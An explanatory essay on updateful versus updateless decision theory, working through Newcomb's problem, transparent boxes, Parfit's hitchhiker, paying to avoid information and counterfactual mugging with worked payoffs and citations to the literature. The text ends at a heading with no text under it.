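# Updateful decision theory and how agents that update on their own past choices can be exploited

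## What it means to update on what has already happened

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and aims. On most accounts, the agent chooses afresh at each moment. It treats everything it has learned as settled, including its own past choices, and picks the act that looks best from there. Such an agent is *updateful*. An *updateless* agent instead follows the plan that was best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything. The two usually behave alike, but when they differ, the updateful agent can end up poorer, and someone who predicts its behaviour can sometimes set up the situation to gain what it loses.

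A small example with invented numbers shows most of the structure. A farmer needs help with her harvest. The help is worth $100 to her, and her neighbour will come over in the morning if he expects her to pay him $30 in the evening. They sign nothing and will never deal with each other again, but he knows her well enough to forecast correctly 99 times in 100 whether she will pay. In the morning, her best plan is to take the help and pay for it, which leaves her $70 ahead. By evening the harvest is in the barn, and paying would cost her $30 and gain her nothing. If she decides afresh then, she will keep the money. Her neighbour can predict this in the morning, so he almost certainly stays at home and she gets no help.

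An article on updateless decision theory at LessWrong, the forum where Wei Dai first set out the theory in 2009, uses the term *dynamic inconsistency* for cases where an agent, given the chance to commit early, would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. For example, someone may want to get up early when they set an alarm in the evening but not when it rings, because they now put a higher value on a few more minutes in bed. The farmer's case is stranger because she wants money just as much at supper as at breakfast, and only what she can take for granted has changed.

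### Newcomb's problem and two ways to value an act

The neighbour is a *predictor*, someone who forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the situation accordingly. The best-known problem about a predictor is Newcomb's, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes it roughly as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. She has since gone away, and nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

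Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. The agent computes expected value conditional on the act:

E(U | a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is an act, o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the value the agent sets on outcome o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent does a. Given that the agent one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent one-boxes. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

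Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects. Outcomes depend on acts under both rules, but CDT takes the dependence to be "causal rather than merely evidential", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. The formula changes by one symbol:

E(U | do(a)) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The *do* notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(a), the agent imagines an intervention that sets its act to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else at the probability it had before. The contents of box B are not downstream, so the probability p that the box is full is the same for either act. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes.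 The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about which of the two chose well. One-boxers point out that the agent who took one box ended up with more money. Two-boxers answer, with the philosopher James Joyce, that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that the CDT agent made the most of the boxes in front of it. Both camps can agree that the CDT agent's own view of one-boxing depends on whether the prediction has already been made. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a CDT agent who may sign a contract to one-box. The agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction, when signing can still affect what goes into the box, but refuses if the offer comes afterwards.

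### Choosing an act, choosing a policy

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of box B. The farmer with a full barn has observed something important, namely that her neighbour came. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sort decision theories by what they do with such an observation, here x. An updateful agent values each *act* given x. An updateless agent values each *policy*, a rule π that specifies an act for every observation the agent might make, and leaves x out of the calculation. Either kind of agent can reckon evidentially or causally, which gives four quantities to maximise:

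- Updateful EDT: E(U | a, x)
- Updateful CDT: E(U | do(a), x)
- Updateless EDT: E(U | π)
- Updateless CDT: E(U | do(π))

Plain "EDT" and "CDT" ordinarily mean the updateful versions. Functional decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, is one theory that selects policies.

With the same payoffs and the same neighbour, the farmer's best choice depends on whether she takes his help as given. Given that he has helped, keeping the money is worth $100 and paying is worth $70, whether she reasons evidentially or causally. Before she knows whether he will help, she can compare policies instead. If her policy is to pay if he helps, he helps 99 times in 100, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $70 = $69.30. If her policy is to keep the money whatever happens, he helps only when he misjudges her, which happens 1 time in 100, so the policy is worth 0.01 × $100 = $1.

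An updateless agent must choose a whole policy instead of a single act, and must do so without conditioning on what it has observed. If the farmer compares whole policies but still takes it as given that the help has come, she will favour keeping the money, just as she would if she compared single acts. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting a policy while conditioning on the observation differs from selecting an act. An agent that ignores the observation but still chooses acts one at a time can also go wrong, as in an example from LessWrong. Someone flips a coin, shows it to an agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. She also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that ignores the coin but picks each act separately may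 settle for $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so, whereas an agent that picks one policy for both sides of the coin gets $20.

A general argument favors updateless choice. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, since "do whatever looks best given what you see" is itself a policy. The reverse is not always possible. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, the two methods give the same result in ordinary problems, where the payoff depends only on what the agent does given what it actually sees. The argument is sound if policies are judged in the morning, before the agent observes anything. But a farmer who sees a full barn that evening and hands over $30 is $30 worse off than she might have been, and a defender of updateful choice will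 ask why she should still care how the policy looked that morning.

### An old plan and an old act

To "update on one's past choices" can mean two things. In one sense, the agent treats an earlier *plan* as history. The farmer intended at breakfast to pay, but by supper she no longer treats that intention as binding. Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, names the two principles that conflict here. Consequentialism, as he uses the term, lets the agent ignore events that might have happened but did not. Dynamic consistency requires it to stick to the plan it made. In standard expected-utility problems, an agent can do both. The farmer cannot, because her neighbour's decision to come depended on what she would later do.

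Wakker also distinguishes past decisions, which the agent must have made to get where it is, from counterfactual decisions, which it would have faced if chance events had gone differently. Every agent has to hold its past decisions fixed. An updateful agent also gives no weight to what it would have done on branches that never happened.

In the other sense, the agent treats an earlier *act* as evidence about facts it cannot see. Having taken both boxes is a strong sign that box B is empty, much as a cough is a sign of a cold. EDT and CDT agents both accept this evidence, but an EDT agent conditions on each possible act while deliberating, whereas a CDT agent updates on its act only once it is done.

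A CDT agent's beliefs can therefore jump after it acts. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and so assigns probability 0.5 to box B being full. It values the two boxes together at 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $501,000, and takes both. It then updates on that choice as it would on any other evidence. The probability that box B is full falls to 0.01, and the agent now values the unopened boxes at $11,000. An EDT agent would have valued two-boxing at $11,000 before choosing.

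A CDT agent that understands its own theory can predict its choice and will start with a probability near 0.01, so in Newcomb's problem the jump almost disappears. Self-knowledge does not always remove the jump. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a sale of boxes in which the buyer's expectation that he will take one box makes the other look better, so he cannot settle on either without regret. Once he has paid, he accepts the seller's lower estimate of what he bought. A trader can use two prices when dealing with an agent whose valuation shifts as it acts, one from before the act and one from after.

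### Three ways through a decision tree

Economists and philosophers have separate terms for agents who face several choices in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces them with the example of Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens unrestrained and then sail home. A naïve Ulysses stays untied because that is the first step of his favorite plan, and he never leaves the island. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees that he would stay, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. Because the song changes what Ulysses wants, the example is a poor test of whether an agent whose preferences don't change should keep to a plan.

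The farmer's preferences don't change, and her decision tree needs only one more branch. Suppose that for $10 a notary will draw up a contract that makes the evening payment binding. Such a contract is a *commitment*, an arrangement made in advance that fixes a later choice. In the morning, she can either give her neighbour a bare promise or go to the notary. In the evening, if she only promised and he came, she can either pay him or keep the money.

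| Chooser | In the morning | In the evening | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: takes each choice as it comes, without forecasting its own later choices | Promises, because promising and then paying looks like the best path | Keeps the money, if the neighbour came at all | $1 |
| Sophisticated: forecasts its later choices and picks the best present act given them | Pays the notary $10 | Pays $30 under the contract | $60 |
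| Resolute: picks the best whole plan at the start and carries it out | Promises | Pays $30, if the neighbour came | $69.30 |

The myopic and the sophisticated farmer are both updateful. Neither would pay in the evening if she were free not to, and the sophisticated one merely knows this about herself and buys protection against it. Protection has a price, and the price can climb. She would sign for any fee below $69, since signing would still leave her with more than the $1 she expects from a bare promise, and a notary who understood how she reasons could charge accordingly. (Usage varies on this point. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, equates "sophisticated" with updateless, whereas on the encyclopedia's definition a sophisticated chooser still does what looks best at each step.)

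The resolute farmer does not need a notary. In Wakker's four-step description of her procedure, she lists every strategy in the tree, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, chooses the best of these distributions, and follows the corresponding strategy to the end. The last step is the difficult one, because it is unclear whether an agent can count on itself to act against its current preferences for the sake of an old plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares this to the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what has already been spent on it. It also raises the suspicion that defenders of resolute choice have changed the problem without saying so, so that the agent is no longer free to choose at the later "choice points".

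The sunk-cost charge against the farmer seems only half fair. Someone who sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive gains nothing from being disposed to do so, whereas the farmer got her harvest in because she was disposed to pay. The other objection is harder to answer. If she is free to choose in the evening, something has to explain why she pays, and an updateful agent does not count "it was the best plan this morning" as a reason.

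### How much damage, and how certain

An agent's way of choosing can harm it to different degrees. The mildest harm is a *missed gain*, where the agent ends with less than another kind of agent would but pays nobody. The CDT agent in Newcomb's problem misses a gain, and so does the farmer whose neighbour stays at home. An *expected loss* occurs when the agent accepts a deal that loses money on average, although it could have declined, such as paying $1 for a ticket worth 75 cents. A *sure loss*, or Dutch book, is a set of deals, each of which the agent accepts, that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who buys a ticket worth $1 if it rains for 60 cents, then sells it back for 40 cents, loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

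Missed gains are weak evidence against a decision theory, because anyone can invent a problem that favours a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards agents for picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which nobody takes as a reason to choose alphabetically. They deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged in this way, since its predictor responds to what the agent does, regardless of how it decides. Voluntary losses are more serious. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a CDT agent who expects to find box B empty would refuse to pay more than $1,000 to play Newcomb's game, so nobody can use the game to take the agent's money. They add that a person may never meet Newcomb's predictor and can ignore the gains she would have missed, but if an agent will voluntarily hand over money, other people have a reason to create the situation in which it does so.

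EDT and CDT agents disagree about how to compute an expectation when a choice is itself evidence, so a CDT agent can dispute that it made a bad bargain on average. But it cannot dispute a loss that occurs in every possible case. Sure-loss arguments have a long history in this field, and one of the best known supports updating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that a sophisticated agent who plans to revise its beliefs in any way other than by Bayes' rule will, in some contrived sequence of choices, do surely worse than it could have done. Updateless choice need not conflict with that result, because an agent can hold exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes and still follow a policy it would have chosen earlier.

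A Dutch book counts against an agent's reasoning only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. A bookmaker who has already seen a coin land tails can sell bets on heads to sensible people, whose losses reflect only their ignorance. This condition seems hard to meet when the person offering the deals also predicts the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the problem by separating the two roles. An outside predictor fills the boxes and passes them to a seller who never looks inside, so the seller and the buyer have the same information about the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer also require that the buyer know all the rules of the game, including any later offers.

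## Seeing the boxes before choosing, and paying not to look

By evening the farmer knows that her neighbour has come, so paying him looks pointless. An agent in Newcomb's problem gains the same kind of knowledge if box B is transparent. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Drescher, who published it in 2006. The agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses, so its choice can depend on what it sees. The predictor therefore puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Otherwise she leaves box B empty.

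Without the condition in italics, an agent could make accurate prediction impossible by taking both boxes whenever box B was full and only box B whenever it was empty. Either forecast would then be false. MacDermott and colleagues draw separate graphs for a predictor who forecasts the agent's rule for choosing and one who forecasts the choice itself.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that takes both boxes whatever it sees will usually find box B empty, and its average is

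0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Another agent has committed itself to leaving the small box when the large one is full, and takes the $1,000 when the large one is empty. It can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

This is $10 more than a one-boxer expects with closed boxes, because an agent that sees box B is empty has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. The commitment increases the agent's expected winnings as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

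Once they have seen the contents, EDT and CDT agents both take two boxes. If box B is full, two boxes are worth $1,001,000 and one is worth $1,000,000. If it is empty, they are worth $1,000 and nothing. With closed boxes, an EDT agent left the $1,000 behind because doing so was evidence that box B was full, but an agent that can see inside already knows whether it is. In MacDermott and colleagues' graphs, a path runs from the agent's act back through its rule for choosing to the prediction, and from there to the payoff. Seeing the contents blocks that path. A CDT agent ignored the path even when the boxes were closed, so it takes both for the same reason as before.

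Transparent boxes are awkward for people who favour EDT on the grounds that one-boxers end up rich. When the boxes are transparent, EDT agents end up as poor as CDT agents, and the money goes to those who leave $1,000 in plain view. Frank Arntzenius calls such people "insane". In *No Regrets* (2007), he grants that everyone can foresee that they will end up richer, but denies that this makes them more rational. This is a version of the complaint that such predictors reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. EDT and CDT agents would both bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 if they could. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, they argue, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, and this avoids the cost of binding oneself.

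### A lift out of the desert

Many people who would take both transparent boxes think differently about a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

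Once she is in town, a traveller who follows EDT or CDT sees that paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. If she knows this about herself in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "precisely equivalent" to the one with transparent boxes, and the payoffs bear them out. Counting being left in the desert as zero, they are:

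| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The other party expects the agent to give up $1,000, and it does | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The other party expects this, and the agent keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The other party does not expect it | $0 | $1,000 |

The right-hand column is $1,000 higher in every row, so an agent has the same reasons in both problems. A traveller who will pay expects 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and one who won't expects $10,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between the committed agent and the two-boxer.

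The problems match less closely in what the other party detects. Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent will do, while the driver tests whether the traveller is sincere. A myopic traveller who has not thought about how things will look in town may sincerely expect to pay. She would pass the test, get her lift and then keep the money, so an updateful agent would survive because she failed to predict her own choice. The problems match only if the traveller knows herself well or the driver forecasts what she will do, as the farmer's neighbour does.

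The driver has also saved the traveller's life and will lose $1,000 if the traveller doesn't pay, whereas Newcomb's predictor has no evident use for the money in box A. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these moral overtones, along with the vividness of cash in a box, explain why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. That seems plausible, so willingness to pay the driver is weak evidence about what to do with the boxes. Someone may pay out of gratitude or because she promised to, and the table includes neither reason.

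### The price of a blindfold

So far the updateful agent has only missed a gain, but when it can choose whether to look, it will pay not to. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe such a case, Optional Newcomb, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Box B starts closed, and the experimenters will reveal its contents before the agent chooses unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor is good at forecasting both whether the agent will pay and which boxes it will take.

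A sophisticated EDT agent works backwards. If it sees inside box B, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this, so refusing to pay is worth $11,000. If the box stays closed, the agent will take only box B, which is worth $990,000. The dollar is therefore a bargain, and with a 99% accurate predictor the agent would pay any fee up to

$990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000

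A myopic EDT agent would not pay, because it doesn't forecast what it will do after looking. It would look, take both boxes and usually leave with $1,000.

Anyone who controls the lid can collect the fee. An attendant who only opens box B doesn't need to predict anything or know what is inside, so she isn't exploiting better information. But she profits only if someone else supplies the million. A predictor who charged the fee herself would pay out $990,000 on average and take in at most $979,000. A third-party attendant ends up with most of the predictor's money, because the agent pays it to her as the fee. She also needs an agent that can't simply shut its eyes, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

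If the offer comes after the predictor has filled the boxes, a CDT agent would consider the fee a waste. Whatever box B holds, an agent that pays and takes one box ends up with less, by the fee plus $1,000, than if it had refused and taken both. A CDT agent wouldn't pay anything for the blindfold, since it takes both boxes with or without one. The EDT agent can reply that those who refuse to pay nearly always find box B empty, which is the same disagreement the two have about the original Newcomb's problem.

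An agent that keeps to a plan is a more telling comparison, because an EDT agent can calculate for itself that the plan-keeper does better. The plan-keeper leaves the small box behind when it sees a full box B, so looking doesn't put the million at risk. It expects $990,010 with the lid open and $990,000 with the lid closed, so it would pay up to $10 to have the lid opened. Isaacs and Levinstein note that an EDT agent in Optional Newcomb would also prefer to commit its later self to one-boxing. The EDT agent pays to keep the lid shut because it isn't offered a way to commit.

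The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that the prediction and the act both arise from the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent can feel their pull (the "tickle", as philosophers call it) before it acts. The agent then learns nothing more about the prediction from the act itself, so an EDT agent would take both boxes even with the lid closed. Such an agent has no reason to fear looking and won't pay the attendant to avoid it. But it also ends up no richer than a CDT agent, so the defence gives up the $979,000. Isaacs and Levinstein think it unclear whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem.

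### How knowing more can make an agent worse off

Paying to avoid information is odd because information is usually useful, and an agent can ignore it when it isn't. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a commonplace of economic theory that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. They find it alarming that EDT agents can expect this, and cite Skyrms (1982), who described such agents being made worse off by learning more about their surroundings or their own dispositions.

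Arntzenius traces the trouble to the way EDT agents compute probabilities. In his version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1, the other holds either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is 90% reliable. Before looking, an agent called Mary values taking only the uncertain box at 0.9 × $10 = $9, and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. These values become $0 and $1 if she sees that the uncertain box is empty, or $10 and $11 if she sees $10 in it. She can therefore tell in advance that she will prefer taking both, whatever she sees.

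Arntzenius holds that a rational agent should not be able to foresee a change like this when the only cause is new evidence. The value it now places on an act should equal the average of the values it expects to place on it later. He calls this principle Weak Desire Reflection, and he shows where EDT breaks it. Let i stand for a piece of news the agent might receive, o for an outcome and a for an act. By the ordinary rules of probability, the agent's present estimate of o given a is

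P(o | a) = Σ P(i | a) · P(o | a, i)

The average of the estimates that it expects to hold after the news is

Σ P(i) · P(o | a, i)

These sums differ only in how they weight the news. The top line weights each piece of news by its probability given the act, and the bottom line by its overall probability. The sums are equal when the act is no evidence about the news. In Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence, since Mary is 90% likely to see $10 if she is going to take one box and only 10% likely if she is going to take both. A CDT agent uses the overall probabilities from the start, so its valuations average out correctly for any news that arrives before it acts, provided it describes the possible causal situations in enough detail.

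Arntzenius supports the principle with the example of a friend who shares your beliefs and aims but has extra information that he isn't allowed to share, so he can only advise you. Arntzenius says that you should surely take his advice, and that your future self is such a friend. If the friend has looked into Mary's boxes, he will tell her to take both.

The example seems weaker to me than it first appears, or at least weaker against an evidentialist than against someone who is undecided.

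Mary knows before she asks that he will tell her to take both boxes, whatever he has seen, so she learns nothing about the boxes from his advice. Most people who follow it also leave with $1. A causalist will answer that they took all the money that was in the boxes.

Looking in the boxes doesn't hurt CDT agents or plan-keepers, but for different reasons. The plan-keeper doesn't let what it sees change the choice that the predictor is predicting. The CDT agent was going to take both boxes anyway, so it had already lost the payoff that an EDT agent is trying to protect.

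### A forecast about one's own bet

Arntzenius also describes a case in which knowing more costs an EDT agent money while a CDT agent appears to do well. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. She must choose one of two bets on each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With nothing else to go on, she compares

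Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

and bets on the Yankees. Now a perfect forecaster tells her, just before each bet, whether she is going to win it. If Mary hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 to her and a bet on the Red Sox $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees cost her $2 and the Red Sox only $1. As an EDT agent she picks the Red Sox either way, and so loses 70 cents a game on average.

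A sophisticated Mary would foresee this and pay up to $1.40 a game to keep the forecaster quiet. At that price she would win 70 cents on the bet but lose 70 cents overall, the same as if she had listened. Unlike the blindfold fee, this payment would come partly out of her own pocket, but only because she has to bet. If she could refuse to play, she would pay no more than the 70 cents she would win.

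Arntzenius says that a CDT agent would go on betting on the Yankees and making 70 cents a game. In a footnote he assumes that this agent has no opinion about which bet he will place, and this assumption matters. Suppose the agent thinks he is equally likely to bet either way, and hears that he will lose. He still gives the Yankees a 90% chance of winning, so he bets on them. He can then infer that the Red Sox are certain to win, and he regrets the bet. If he had known all along that he would back the Yankees, he would have inferred from the announcement that the Red Sox would win, and backed them instead. If he had expected to back the Red Sox, he would have switched to the Yankees for the same reason. A CDT agent who knows himself well therefore has no stable choice here, which makes the comparison with EDT less clear than the averages suggest.

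The forecast is peculiar because it links the result to Mary's choice without telling her the result. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* discusses a similar case. Santa has left a toy for one child and a lump of coal for the other, and an oracle tells you that whichever gift you put a sticker on will contain the toy. An EDT agent puts the sticker on its own gift. Gallow thinks the agent confuses control over what it believes with control over what is in the box, since the sticker doesn't move the toy. Mary's bet likewise has no influence on who wins the game. Philosophers disagree about how much such cases can show. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* reports that David Lewis, a leading causal decision theorist, thought intuitions about them were too unclear to settle which theory is right.

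In an evidentialist reply, *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that causes may come after their effects. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. One way to develop this objection is to sort the bets by what the bettor had heard. Among people who heard that they would win, those who backed the Red Sox made $2 and those who backed the Yankees made $1. Among people who heard that they would lose, the Red Sox backers again did $1 better, so Mary comes out behind only if the two groups are pooled.

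That defence is awkward for evidentialists, because causalists say much the same about Newcomb's problem. In Isaacs and Levinstein's version of the causalist reply, two-boxers do better both among people who walk into a room with a full box and among those who walk into a room with an empty one. An evidentialist who groups the baseball bets in this way needs a reason not to group the Newcomb cases by what is in the box. One available reason is that Mary has heard the forecast, while Newcomb's agent has not seen into box B. But this makes the argument from riches depend on what the agent knows when it chooses, and an agent that can choose what to know will then have a reason to pay to remain ignorant.

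### Paying to make bad news less informative

Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard Optional Newcomb as the worst case for EDT, because the fee at least protects the agent from a later choice it already thinks is bad. In their own example, the agent has no such justification. They want to show that Lewis was right to say that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that it favours acts that improve the news without improving anything else.

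Kidnappers secretly toss a fair coin. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, a light in his cell flashes red or green in each of two rounds. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way every time he sees red. He now sees a red flash.

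If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself in the first, so the red flash is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that the chance of torture is then about 86.7%, in a version where one flash is bright and the other dim so that John never has the same experience twice. An EDT agent who cares much more about torture than about money therefore pays. But the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as non-payers. Paying only gives John evidence that he also paid earlier, which makes the red light a less reliable sign that he will be tortured.

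Agents who follow CDT or functional decision theory keep the dollar. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because the relevant evidence is what John does, whatever he felt beforehand. Defenders of EDT could instead adopt a view of evidence about one's own place in time on which John learns only that he sees red at least once. In the original version, the chance of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not. This reply fails in the version with bright and dim lights. A defender could also require that an act still look best once the agent is sure of doing it, which Isaacs and Levinstein concede would plausibly change the verdict. They are sceptical of such requirements because in some problems no act meets them.

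### A coin that is better left unseen

In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024), an agent loses by seeing an ordinary coin, without being told anything about its own future. The game has two players, Chooser and Demon. Chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and publicly announces Up or Down. Demon cannot see the coin but has already predicted Chooser's strategy, meaning what Chooser would announce on heads and on tails. After hearing the announcement, Demon tries to guess how the coin landed.

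On heads, Up gives Chooser 40 units if Demon guesses heads and 400 if Demon guesses tails, while Down gives nothing. Any sensible Chooser goes Up, and Demon knows this. On tails, Up gives 40 if Demon guesses heads and 28 if Demon guesses tails, and Down gives 0 or 44. When the announcement tells Demon nothing or comes as a surprise, Demon tosses a coin of its own to make the guess. Chooser's average payoffs on tails are then:

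| Chooser's announcement on tails | Demon predicted Up on tails | Demon predicted Down on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent trusts Demon to have predicted correctly, so it compares 34 with 44 and goes Down. Because it goes Up on heads and Down on tails, its announcement always reveals how the coin landed, and it gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. Weatherson compares it with an agent that follows a version of CDT defended by Gallow, which here means choosing the row with the higher total. Up totals 74 and Down totals 66, so this agent goes Up on tails as well as heads, and its announcement doesn't reveal the coin. Its four equally likely payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 average 127.

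The difference gives someone another chance to charge the agent a fee. An EDT agent that could not see the coin would go Up and expect 127 units, so it would pay up to 85 not to see it. Other versions of CDT would not necessarily avoid this. Weatherson lists four answers causal decision theorists have given to choices like the one on tails. On one of them, which he attributes to Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson, the agent goes Down, as an EDT agent does.

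In an earlier example by Ian Wells, an EDT agent pays at one step to restrict its choice at the next, and ends up poorer than any CDT agent. Arif Ahmed objected that the comparison is unfair because the EDT agent expects to choose by EDT later and the CDT agent by CDT, so they start with different evidence and face different problems. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this objection, but Weatherson rejects it. He argues that one-boxers and two-boxers also have different expectations about what is in box B, so if that makes a comparison unfair, nobody can use Newcomb's problem to show that EDT agents do better. His own game avoids the dispute because, when the coin lands tails, every Chooser has the same beliefs about what it would have done on heads and what Demon expected it to do.

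Weatherson is criticizing the practice of judging theories by who ends up richer, and does not conclude that EDT is false. He shows how arbitrary the results can be by replacing the payoff of 400 with x. As long as x is positive, both agents act the same way as before. The EDT agent still averages 42 and the causal agent averages (108 + x)/4, so the EDT agent is ahead when x is below 60 and behind when it is above. Which agent ends up richer therefore depends on a payoff that is available only on heads, even though the two agents disagree only about tails.

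An agent that picked its policy before the coin landed would reveal the coin when x was below 60 and conceal it when x was above 60, so it would do at least as well as either of the other agents in every version of the game. Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of such theories may cite these winnings as support. He thinks there are separate arguments against the theories, especially in cases where the agent knows that a usually reliable predictor has made a mistake.

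## A request for payment after a lost coin toss

In *counterfactual mugging*, someone asks an agent to pay for a prize it already knows it has missed, whereas an agent that leaves $1,000 in a transparent box can see the million its policy has brought it. A predictor whom the agent knows to be honest tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent doesn't know about the game until she arrives, explains the rules and reports that the coin landed tails. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the LessWrong post that introduced the problem, adds that the agent will never meet her again.

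Before the toss, and with a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

With a perfect predictor, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, since no money changes hands however the coin lands. If she is right only 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 on average and refusing $50. Paying is the better policy as long as her accuracy is above 50.5%.

Once the coin has landed tails, EDT and CDT agents both refuse. If x is the news that it landed tails, an EDT agent compares

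E(U | pay, x) = −$100

E(U | refuse, x) = $0

A CDT agent uses do(pay) and do(refuse) in the same calculation and gets the same numbers. Paying, like one-boxing, is evidence about the predictor's forecast, since it suggests that she would have paid on heads, but the agent already knows that the coin didn't land heads. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same two verdicts and contrasts them with updateless decision theory, which pays because the agent's decision affects what it gets on both heads and tails.

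### What a commitment would sell for

Both agents would have bound themselves to pay if they had heard about the game in time. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent owes a third party $1,000 if it refuses the predictor. After tails, the agent would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would pay even if it decided afresh. As with the contract to one-box, a CDT agent will sign only if the predictor hasn't yet made her forecast. After that, it thinks that signing can't bring in the $10,000 and will cost it $50 on average. An EDT agent will sign at any time before it learns how the coin landed.

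A sophisticated agent that expects to refuse would pay up to $4,950 for the contract. At that price the contract is an even bet, leaving the agent $5,050 ahead on heads and $5,050 behind on tails. A seller who charges $4,900 leaves the agent $50 better off on average and takes the rest of the agent's expected gain, without needing to forecast anything or see the coin. An agent that would pay the predictor without a contract doesn't need to buy one, so it keeps the whole $4,950 on average.

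The contract is only worth buying if the agent can't get out of it. After tails, an agent that decides afresh would pay almost $100 for a release. Suppose the seller offers one for $90. The predictor foresees that the agent will accept, so she pays nothing on heads. The agent then loses money either way: the seller's fee on heads, and the fee plus $90 on tails. Only a myopic agent, or one that hadn't heard about the release, would buy the contract. A sophisticated agent would see that the contract wouldn't bind it and would decline.

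### Dai's proposal

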